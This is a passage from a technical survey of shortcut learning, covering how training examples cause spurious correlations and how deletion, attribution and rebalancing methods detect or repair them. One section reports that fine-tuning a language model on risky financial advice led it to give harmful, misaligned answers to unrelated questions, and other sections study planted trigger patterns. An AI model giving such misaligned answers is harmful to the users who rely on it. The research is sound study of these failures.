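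These experiments add a shortcut, whereas Mulchandani and Kim tested whether deleting training examples can remove one. They trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA portraits, using 5,000 women without glasses, 2,500 men without glasses and 2,500 men with glasses. The network tended to classify women with glasses as men. Deleting the hardest 10% of the men with glasses significantly improved accuracy on women with glasses and barely changed overall accuracy. By the counts above, that is 250 images, but they report it as 1% of the training set, which would be 100. Deleting as many as 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement, so the remaining 75 or so hard images were enough to sustain the shortcut.

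Every deleted image carries the spurious feature, as in Bouadi and colleagues' stricter test. The result for easy images differs from the result on the thirteen-example dataset, where deleting all the easy majority examples repaired the failure. Unlike the squared loss used there, cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) has almost no gradient on an example the network already classifies with confidence.

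### How few examples are enough

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few training examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in three datasets with at least 50,000 training images each. They measured the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With the strongest pattern, random noise spread across the whole image, one to three altered training images were enough to raise this share significantly.

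A rise of 0.1 in probability often leaves the predicted class unchanged. Accuracy on test images with the pattern fell noticeably only once about 10 to 100 training images had been altered. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed throughout, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

The number of examples needed also depended on the pattern and the network. For a small patch in one corner, simple fully connected networks learned the correlation from fewer than 100 examples, convolutional networks needed slightly more, and the deeper image networks did not learn it. Larger networks of the same type were not more susceptible.

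The result was weaker for natural images. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled with both an object and a setting, such as autumn or dim light. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few images of a single object in that setting. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the network significantly more likely to predict that object for other test photographs with the same setting.

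Most of this evidence comes from training data without counterexamples. The line, the word "never", the glasses and the noise pattern each appeared with only one label. Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples, so a few more waterbirds on water would presumably matter much less there. The exception is Mulchandani and Kim's test on the standard MultiNLI data, which do contain counterexamples. They found the same pattern there: deleting hard contradictions with negation words raised worst-group accuracy, but deleting easy ones did not.

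Even when a few known examples cause a shortcut, standard approximations can fail to detect their effect. Yang and colleagues took networks trained with 3 to 100 altered images and tried to remove the resulting spurious correlation without retraining from scratch. One method continued training for 70 epochs without the altered images, and the other used influence functions to estimate the parameters the network would have had without them. Both left the correlation about as strong as before.

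Retraining from scratch without those images would have prevented the correlation, because the network would never have seen the pattern. The images therefore caused the whole effect, but the influence estimate attributed almost none of it to them, probably because the network had memorised them, which drives influence estimates towards zero.

### The argument that the loss favours shortcuts

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, locate the cause in the training objective. They ask why a network would use a shortcut when the core feature alone could bring the loss to zero, and answer with a linear model. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, a spurious feature z that equals y in 90% of cases, and random noise δ:

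$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta)$$

The second entry is a perfect core feature. The factor B makes the spurious feature larger, so the model learns it faster. With 1,000 examples, 300 dimensions and B = 10, logistic regression classified every training example correctly. But when the correlation between z and y was reversed at test time, accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 epochs.

If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

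$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

A rough count, simplified from the paper's proof, shows how this can favour the shortcut. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, for a squared length of 1. Using the spurious feature takes a weight of only 1/B, but it leaves each of the k counterexamples with a margin of −1. The model can raise these margins to 1 by memorising the counterexamples' noise. In d dimensions, this adds about 4k/d to the squared length, for a total of

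$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

The shortcut has the advantage when this total is well below 1, which requires a large B and many noise dimensions per counterexample. The result holds even for models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' earlier explanation relied on very large models. In the experiment, however, k was about 100, which makes the total about 1.3, so slow training may also have contributed to the failure.

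Puli and colleagues then changed the loss so that very large margins no longer reduce it. One version adds a penalty on the square of the model's output. With the same training data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, averaged over two runs. Under standard training, changing only the learning rate and the penalty on large weights also moved the CelebA result by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism, since high values of both settings keep margins from growing.

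These gains show that how far a model relies on a shortcut depends on more than the data. However, they do not imply that responsibility for the shortcut is spread across the whole dataset. A max-margin solution depends only on the examples whose margin is exactly 1, so deleting any other example leaves it unchanged. The linear model also assumes that the core feature is equally clear in every example, so its majority examples differ only in their noise, and none is equivalent to Mulchandani and Kim's hard photographs.

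Puli and colleagues point out that reweighting the training examples leaves the max-margin solution unchanged, while deleting some of them can change it. An influence function would therefore miss effects of deletion in a model trained all the way to that solution. Real training stops earlier, which is one reason reweighting can still work.

### Habits that survive deletion

The strongest evidence that influence is spread across many training examples comes from a language model. For a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 25,000 examples of an assistant answering users. They then studied seven of the model's habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests. These broad habits are not shortcuts, because they do not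 rely on a spurious feature that misleads the model on some group of inputs.

For each habit, Rosser and Lee ranked all the examples with several methods, including the influence-function method EK-FAC, a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input), and a second language model used to judge each example. They then deleted the top 10% or 25%, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with that of random deletion.

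For most habits, no method clearly beat random deletion. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model validate users' feelings any less. When Rosser and Lee deleted more and more examples in the judge's order, the habit of presenting both sides weakened, but no faster than with random deletion. Removing all bold markers from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

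A failed removal test can also mean that the ranking was poor, so Rosser and Lee ran a control with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture led the model to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete:

| Method | Financial examples among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
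|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe passed this test, so their failure on the broad habits is some evidence about whether responsible examples exist. EK-FAC barely beat random deletion even here, so its failure is little evidence either way. It also deleted more of the financial examples than the activation method did, but reduced the misaligned answers far less. The control shows that deletion can work when the responsible examples have a recognisable common source. It does not show that the behaviour is concentrated in a few examples, because the planted ones made up half of the data.

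Another experiment supports the view that the habits are spread across the dataset, and it does not rely on any ranking. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, although bold type and validating feelings were less prominent. Refusal did not increase. It was also the only habit that targeted deletion clearly reduced, and it came back when they added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data.

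They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in an earlier training stage, which included conversations with an assistant, and that fine-tuning brought them out. If so, the responsible examples may lie outside the 25,000 that the methods ranked. Deletion was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings, when they started from a version of the model before that stage. An image classifier could have a similar problem if it learned to rely on backgrounds partly during pretraining on ImageNet, since scores for the Waterbirds images would not cover the ImageNet images.

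### Delete the hard examples or repeat them?

Mulchandani and Kim delete the examples with the highest error. Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, repeats the training examples that its first model misclassifies. Both methods improve worst-group accuracy, although they seem to treat the same examples in opposite ways.

The conflict disappears once one asks what makes an example hard. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for very wide networks early in training. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and α the share of majority examples in the training data. The spurious feature pushes the model in one direction on a share α of the examples and in the other direction on the rest, so its net effect is proportional to 2α − 1. In simplified form, the early margins are proportional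 to

$$\beta_c + (2\alpha-1)\beta_s \ \text{ (majority)}, \qquad \beta_c - (2\alpha-1)\beta_s \ \text{ (minority)}$$

If (2α − 1)β_s is greater than β_c, the network at first classifies majority examples correctly and counterexamples wrongly. High loss then identifies the counterexamples, whether the bird is clear or blurred. In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the background needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird for this to happen.

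For the portraits with glasses, by contrast, the shortcut is right for 7,500 of the 10,000 images if we treat the absence of glasses as the feature that goes with women. This makes α 0.75, so glasses would have to be twice as strong as all the other signs of gender combined. If they are weaker, the loss mainly reflects how hard the face is to classify.

Mulchandani and Kim's measurements fit this account. When the line in CIFAR-10 images was strong, almost all the images containing it were in the easier half of the training data. When the line was weaker, the images containing it were spread evenly across all levels of difficulty, although the network still misclassified 14% of the test images because of the line. The men with glasses were also spread evenly. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the data contained almost half of the examples with negation words, and the hardest quarter contained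 15%.

| | Strong shortcut | Weak shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Waterbirds | Men with glasses |
| What makes an example hard | The spurious feature points to the wrong label | The core feature is difficult to recognise |
| What the hardest examples include | Mostly counterexamples | Hard examples with and without the spurious feature |
| What helps | Repeating them | Deleting them |

When the shortcut is weak, deletion works without group labels. Examples with the spurious feature are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, so the hardest 10% of each class includes roughly the hardest 10% of those examples. Deleting the hardest examples in each class reduced the failure in the portraits with glasses. It also worked on a set of ImageNet photographs in which networks mistook dog sleds for skis because both appear with snow and trees.

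When the shortcut is strong, the same rule would delete the counterexamples and make the failure worse. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels and delete the hardest examples only within the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI.

The Waterbirds figure is weak evidence that difficulty matters, because Mulchandani and Kim also deleted images until both classes were the same size. Discarding examples to balance the groups had already given 89.1% on Waterbirds in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. The same method gave only 67.8% on MultiNLI in Jain and colleagues' experiments, so choosing the hard examples probably contributed on that dataset.

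Just Train Twice has the opposite limitation. It works only when the shortcut is strong enough that the first model misclassifies the counterexamples. Mulchandani and Kim report that the usual ways of separating the groups failed on the portraits, even when half of the men wore glasses. Training must also stop before the first model memorises the counterexamples, because it then no longer misclassifies them. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes the same problem in a related method, whose first model must neither underfit nor overfit.

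A developer therefore cannot use a difficulty score to decide whether to delete an example or repeat it. Attribution scores have an advantage here because they are signed, and the sign was correct for the counterexample in the thirteen-example dataset.

### What pruning does to the groups

Many developers delete training data simply to save computation. They score each example and keep a small subset, called a coreset, that should train a model almost as well as the full dataset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested how this affects shortcuts on ten datasets. They measured the bias of a subset by the strongest link between a label y and a value a of the spurious feature:

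$$\max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

A bias of 1 means that background and label are uncorrelated. With two equally common backgrounds, the maximum is 2, which means that at least one background appears with only one label. In one dataset of cars with a misleading object beside them, a random 10% of the data had a bias of 1.92. The hardest 10% by EL2N had a bias of 1.54, and the easiest 10% had a bias of 2.0. Selecting examples by similarity in a pretrained network left the bias almost unchanged, whichever end of the ranking the researchers kept.

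Lower bias did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest 40% of examples gave 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 30.2% for the easiest 40%. The hardest 40% beat the random subset on six of the ten datasets, tied on one, and did worse by 14 to 21 points on CivilComments, MultiNLI and CelebA. Some models in this comparison also lost more than ten points of average accuracy.

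Very small subsets of the hardest examples worked especially badly, even though they had the lowest bias. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets with the same number of examples from each group and varied only which examples they chose. Choosing the hardest examples from each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing each example picked by Just Train Twice with a random one from the same group made little difference. Individual examples may matter more when few remain. Very hard examples also include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, from which a model learns little about the rest of their group. In several cases where very small subsets of the hardest examples had failed, leaving out the hardest 3% of the data improved worst-group accuracy.

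### Measuring the difficulty of each feature separately

Since a single difficulty score mixes the effects of both features, Fazla and Hashemi compute two. They first train a model that is meant to learn only the shortcut. After each epoch, they give more weight to the examples on which it already has a low loss, which strengthens its reliance on the spurious feature. They then freeze this model, f_s, and train a second one, f_c, with the loss

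$$\ell\big(y,\; f_c(x) + \log f_s(x)\big)$$

The first model, now frozen, already fits the examples that the shortcut classifies correctly, so the second model can reduce the loss more by learning the core feature. An example's average loss over the first model's training measures how difficult its spurious feature is, and its average loss over the second model's training, the core score, measures how difficult its core feature is. As a check, Fazla and Hashemi compared the core scores of Waterbirds images with the difficulty of the same birds without their backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the two sets of values had a cosine similarity of 0.92.

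Their selection method reconciles the two pieces of advice above. It first keeps examples with a difficult spurious feature, most of which should be counterexamples. It then fills the remaining places with majority examples. If there is room for many, it gives priority to those with an easy core feature; if there is room for only a few, it chooses across all levels of difficulty. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for different ways of choosing a tenth of the training data. In UrbanCars-B, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the background is the spurious feature.

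| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, classes balanced | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 10% by EL2N | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

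Keeping only the hardest tenth of training examples, as ranked by EL2N, helped on Waterbirds but did severe damage on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. Fazla and Hashemi's method did better than training on the full dataset in all four cases, although average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

The fifth row helps separate the effect of balancing the groups from the effect of choosing particular examples. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, a random subset with balanced groups did about as well as the selected one, so the choice of individual images added little. On the coloured digits, the selected subset did 12 points better, but the random balanced one varied by about 14 points between runs. MetaShift gives the best evidence that the choice within groups matters, because the selected subset did nine points better and results varied by two to three points between runs.

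## Finding the failure before deployment, without group labels

Data attribution traces a measure of a model's behavior back to training examples, but someone has to choose that measure first. D3M and GSR, the two methods that score training examples by their effect on the worst-performing group, compute it from validation images with group labels. Whoever wrote those labels already suspected that the image background mattered, and forming that suspicion is arguably the hardest part of the work.

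A developer who has not made that guess may still have images of waterbirds on land in the validation set, but they are not marked as a separate group. The developer can then see the model's errors without knowing what they have in common. If every waterbird in the available data is on water, the developer has no such errors to examine.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Finding the worst group without labels is impossible in general, as Jain and colleagues explain. If any set of examples can count as a group, then the examples a classifier gets wrong form a group on which its accuracy is zero. This is true of every classifier that makes at least one mistake, however much it has been improved. Worst-group accuracy is therefore meaningful only if we restrict which sets of examples count as groups.

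Jain and colleagues consider only groups of images that are "data-isolated", meaning that the model's predictions on the group rely on different training examples than its predictions on everything else. Attribution scores make it possible to apply this assumption. Each validation image has one score per training example, and two images rely on different training data if their scores, treated as vectors, point in different directions.

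The thirteen-example dataset, with its easy and hard majority examples and one counterexample, shows what such lists look like. Each row below gives the influence estimate of how much one training example of each type raises the margin on a validation example:

| Validation example | Each easy example | Each hard example | The counterexample | Position on the top component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
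| Clear waterbird on water | −0.028 | +0.011 | +0.099 | +0.09 |
| Blurred waterbird on water | −0.006 | +0.039 | −0.198 | −0.22 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.017 | −0.066 | +0.496 | +0.52 |

The hard examples raise the margin for waterbirds on water and lower it for waterbirds on land. This shortcut is visible in the scores without group labels.

The last column comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the lists vary most. With equal numbers of the three kinds of validation example, the waterbirds on land lie at one end of that direction and the blurred waterbirds on water at the other. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so one still has to find the failing end by checking the accuracy at each, which requires only the ordinary class labels.

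### AUTO-D3M

Jain and colleagues built this idea into AUTO-D3M, a version of D3M that needs no group labels. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Use TRAK to score every training example for every validation image in the class, and stack the scores into a matrix T, with one row per validation image.
2. Compute the top principal component v of T.
3. Split the validation images into two pseudo-groups according to their position along v:

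$$g(z) = \mathbf{1}\{\tau(z)^\top v \ge \lambda\}$$

4. Run D3M with the pseudo-groups in place of real ones.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CelebA-Age | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M with real group labels | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

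AUTO-D3M achieved at least 79% of D3M's improvement on every dataset, and all of it on CelebA-Age. Jain and colleagues also chose the retraining settings without group labels, whereas many methods advertised as label-free use group labels for this step.

For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked through the principal components by hand and picked the one that separated sentence pairs with negation words from those without. They knew that negation was the shortcut, so the 75.0% is not a label-free result.

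The other choice is the threshold λ, which they set so that the worse-performing pseudo-group contains 35% of the validation examples in its class. How well this works should depend on how common the failing group is. Fewer than 6% of the blond people in the CelebA training set are men. If the validation set has the same mix, a pseudo-group with 35% of the blond portraits can be at most 16% men, and D3M would mostly be averaging scores for women. That may be why AUTO-D3M scores six points below D3M on hair colour but matches it on CelebA-Age, where a fifth of the training examples belong to minority groups.

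Waterbirds is an unusually favourable case because half of each kind of bird in its validation set are on the wrong background, so this difference is likely to dominate the scores. A developer who did not suspect the background would have no reason to collect such a set. A validation set drawn like the training data would have about 5% of its waterbirds on land.

ImageNet was a more realistic test because it has no group labels. Jain and colleagues held out a tenth of the training set for validation, computed the top component for seven classes, and looked at the images at each extreme. For four of these classes, they report worst-group accuracy in per cent:

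| Class | What differs between the extremes | Standard training | AUTO-D3M | D3M with groups sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Colour of the coat | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| Tench (a fish) | Whether a person is present | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or uncooked | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

AUTO-D3M came close to the hand-sorted version for cauliflowers and strawberries. Its two-point gain on tench could easily be due to chance, because there are 50 test images per class. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by at most about 0.2 points.

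The test groups came from people's descriptions of the components, so the experiment measures how well AUTO-D3M repairs the failures it has found and cannot reveal failures that the top component missed. The biases AUTO-D3M found match ones that two earlier studies reported. This is good evidence that the biases are real, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a shortcut nobody has documented.

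### Naming the feature and testing it

A principal component is only a list of weights, and a person has to work out what the images at its extremes have in common. That description could be wrong, so it needs a test of its own. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, included one. Their method compares two ways of training on the same data, such as with and without pretraining on ImageNet. It computes a datamodel for each test image under both and removes from the first whatever it shares with the second:

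$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \mathrm{proj}_{\theta^{(2)}}\,\theta^{(1)}$$

The top principal components of these residuals pick out test images for which the two kinds of network rely on different training data. A person then guesses what feature those images share, adds it to random images, and measures how much the predictions change.

On Waterbirds, adding a yellow patch raised the average confidence in "landbird" by 12% in networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% in pretrained ones. A human face in the background raised it by 4% in pretrained networks and lowered it by 1% in those trained from scratch. Neither feature is the shortcut Waterbirds was designed to contain, so the method can find unplanned shortcuts. But it can only find differences between the two kinds of network. If both rely on water in the same way, the projection removes the part of the scores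 that would show it.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, make the guessing easier by locating the responsible part of a training image. They score a training image by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the test image's. They then differentiate this score with respect to the training image's pixels to map which of them matter for that test image.

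To test the method on a known shortcut, the researchers pasted a red square into the corner of training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard method that highlights the important parts of a test image, mainly marked the sheep. It could hardly mark the cause of the error, which was the absence of the square. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the method's pixel maps highlighted the square.

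This experiment needs misclassified images of sheep but no group labels. Its weak point is the cosine score, which Bacha and George chose over influence functions partly because it returned images that looked like the test image, whereas influence functions often returned outliers. Resemblance makes the list of images easier to read, but it is poor evidence of what caused an error. They checked the pixel maps by taking a single training step on a partly masked image. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. They did not retrain the model without the images they had found.

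For text, one can start from the feature instead of the training examples. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier still tends to predict that label for training examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. For the remaining patterns, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second model checks the edit. The change in the classifier's confidence shows whether the classifier relied on the pattern.

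On MultiNLI, this procedure proposed ten patterns, including two known shortcuts, negation words and words shared between the two sentences. The edits confirmed nine of the patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, both older language models. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

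The programs can also label groups automatically. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used them to form the groups for DFR. Worst-group accuracy with BERT rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-written labels. Six of the ten patterns mentioned demographic identities, and together they covered six of the dataset's eight identities. Groups built from the ten words most strongly associated with the labels gave 64.8%. With a different repair method, those ten words gave better results than the ten patterns (69.3% against 66.0%), so the patterns' advantage depends on the repair method.

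D3M could presumably also use such automatic labels for its validation set, which would give attribution a target without human annotation. The main limit is that a short program must be able to detect the pattern, which usually rules out a topic, a writing style, or a lake behind a bird.

### A much cheaper signal

AUTO-D3M trains 100 networks to compute its scores. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gets a similar result on Waterbirds from a single network. Kumar blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. Within each class, the images whose prediction changes form one pseudo-group and the rest form another. Kumar then trains a new network on batches in which all pseudo-groups are equally common.

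| Group | Training images flagged | Test accuracy, standard training | After rebalancing by blur | After rebalancing by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, almost the same as AUTO-D3M's rise from 57.9% to 81.0%, although the two experiments used different networks. The blur test flagged 462 images and found 70% of the counterexamples, but only 37% of the flagged images were counterexamples. Kumar argues that giving extra weight to the wrongly flagged majority images does little harm.

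The evidence is thin. It comes from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur or compare the method with published alternatives.

I doubt the explanation is quite right, too.

In Kumar's account, the network memorises counterexamples one by one, and memorised predictions break easily. But blurring also erases the fine detail of a bird while leaving the colours of a lake or a forest intact. The network may therefore be relying on the background, which gives the wrong answer for exactly the counterexamples. In that case, the method works because the shortcut in Waterbirds is coarse and the core feature is fine. When the shortcut is a small detail, such as a hospital's metal token on an X-ray, blurring might remove the shortcut instead of the core feature.

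Self-influence, an attribution signal that needs no target, measures how much a training example affects its own loss. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, found that it detected randomly mislabelled examples well but was much worse at finding examples of a class they had made rare. On two datasets with several classes, the detection score was close to zero when they summed influence over all of training. On one of these, self-influence from the first epoch alone found all the rare examples. This suggests that totals over a whole training run can hide a signal that is strong early on, though a rare class is not the same as a minority group.

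### Repairing one shortcut can strengthen another

AUTO-D3M splits each class along one component, so it addresses one shortcut per class at a time. Real data often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) showed that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength, and the margin on a group is the strength of the core feature, plus that of every shortcut that points to the right label, minus that of every shortcut that points to the wrong one. Suppose the bird has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2:

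| Group | Margin with both shortcuts | Margin without the watermark shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Removing the watermark shortcut raises the lowest margin from −3 to −1. But the model now misclassifies the group in which only the background misleads, because the watermark had been compensating for the background. Alavi proves that removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower the accuracy of individual groups.

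The same thing happened with photographs of birds that had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Alavi removed a shortcut by randomising it in the training images. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

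These results concern edited images, but deleting training examples could plausibly have the same side effect. A developer who uses AUTO-D3M should therefore check more than the two pseudo-groups it creates.

A test can also miss a shortcut when the model relies on several. Alavi trained networks on images of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts and randomised one at a time. A test that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, because the other seven shortcuts kept the predictions the same. A test based on the change in the margin found all eight. Kumar's blur test counts changed predictions, so it may miss shortcuts for the same reason.

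### Explanations and unsuspected shortcuts

Everything so far relies on failing examples in the validation set. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user has no such examples and does not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They then compared networks that clearly relied on the added signal with networks that did not.

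One explanation they tested ranked training images using influence functions. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. For ordinary test images, the rankings from the two kinds of network did not differ significantly. This comparison was crude, since it counted only how many of the top-ranked images shared the test image's class. Two rankings could have the same count and still contain quite different images.

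Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, most of them with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Some had received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, sound model | Warning, shortcut model |
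|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Map of important pixels (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw the ranking of training images were more cautious than those who saw no explanation, but they gave the sound model and the model with the shortcut the same rating, with or without a warning. Only participants who received a warning and saw the test of named concepts clearly rejected the model with the shortcut.

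*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the study's general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. The study is still a fair warning against reading through lists of influential images in the hope of noticing something odd. AUTO-D3M is less work for the reader because it compares many validation images and shows only the extremes, but those validation images must include some on which the model fails.

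### When the core feature and the shortcut always agree

If every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, a rule that uses only the bird and a rule that uses only the background give the same answer on every training image. This is also true of any subset of those images, so deleting images cannot leave evidence that favors one rule over the other.

A linear model makes this exact. Let the core feature have strength 1 and the spurious feature strength B in every training example, both pointing to the correct label. Each example then imposes the same condition on the weights, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are

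$$w_c + B\,w_s = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_c = \frac{1}{1+B^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{B}{1+B^2}$$

On a waterbird on land, where the spurious feature points the other way, the margin is

$$w_c - B\,w_s = \frac{1-B^2}{1+B^2}$$

With B = 3, this is −0.8, a confident mistake. Deleting any set of examples leaves it at −0.8, as long as at least one example remains, so the true effect of every such deletion is zero. The model relies more on the background because that feature is larger, and no particular training example is responsible.

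Real photographs differ in how clearly they show the bird, so deleting some of them could still change what a network learns. In Mulchandani and Kim's portraits, for example, deleting the hardest men with glasses helped even though no woman in the training set wore glasses. But that training set also contained men without glasses, which encouraged the network to learn other features, whereas a perfectly correlated training set has no such examples.

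A deeper problem is that the data do not determine which of the two features is the core one. Alavi gives a short proof. Two tasks can have identical training data even though the label depends on the bird in one and on the scenery in the other. The test images on which the two features disagree are also the same in both tasks, but their correct labels are opposite. Every prediction on these images is therefore right in exactly one of the tasks, so a classifier's accuracies on them in the two tasks add up to 100%, for example 90% in one and 10% in the other.

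The proof also covers features that sometimes disagree with the label, so even with counterexamples, someone has to decide that the task is about birds.

### Constructing the missing test images

Someone who has made that decision can construct the missing examples. In the linear model above, including one correctly labelled waterbird on land adds a second condition, w_c − B w_s = 1. The only weights that satisfy both conditions are a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0, which fixes the failure completely.

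Constructed images can also serve as attribution targets. In a second experiment, Bacha and George pasted a coloured patch onto some training images of dogs and trained networks to tell dogs from ships and cars. They then pasted the same patch onto test images of ships, which never had it in training. As the share of dogs with the patch grew, the networks soon began to mistake these ships for dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the patch stayed high until nearly all the training dogs had it, so ordinary test images would have revealed the problem much later. For each of a few such ships, Bacha and George found the ten most harmful training images, and their pixel maps concentrated increasingly on the patch.

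This works only for shortcuts that someone thinks to test. Alavi tried to automate the search for candidates by comparing images on which a model fails or is unsure with those it classifies most confidently. The method uses language and vision models to describe the differences, then tests each description by editing the image. On Waterbirds, it correctly identified the background as the shortcut.

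Making good edits was harder than naming the shortcut. When Alavi used the exact tools for swapping backgrounds and retrained on the edited images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.1% to 93.5%. Edits from an image generator raised it to only 80.0%, and they brought no improvement on CelebA hair colour. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the type of background.

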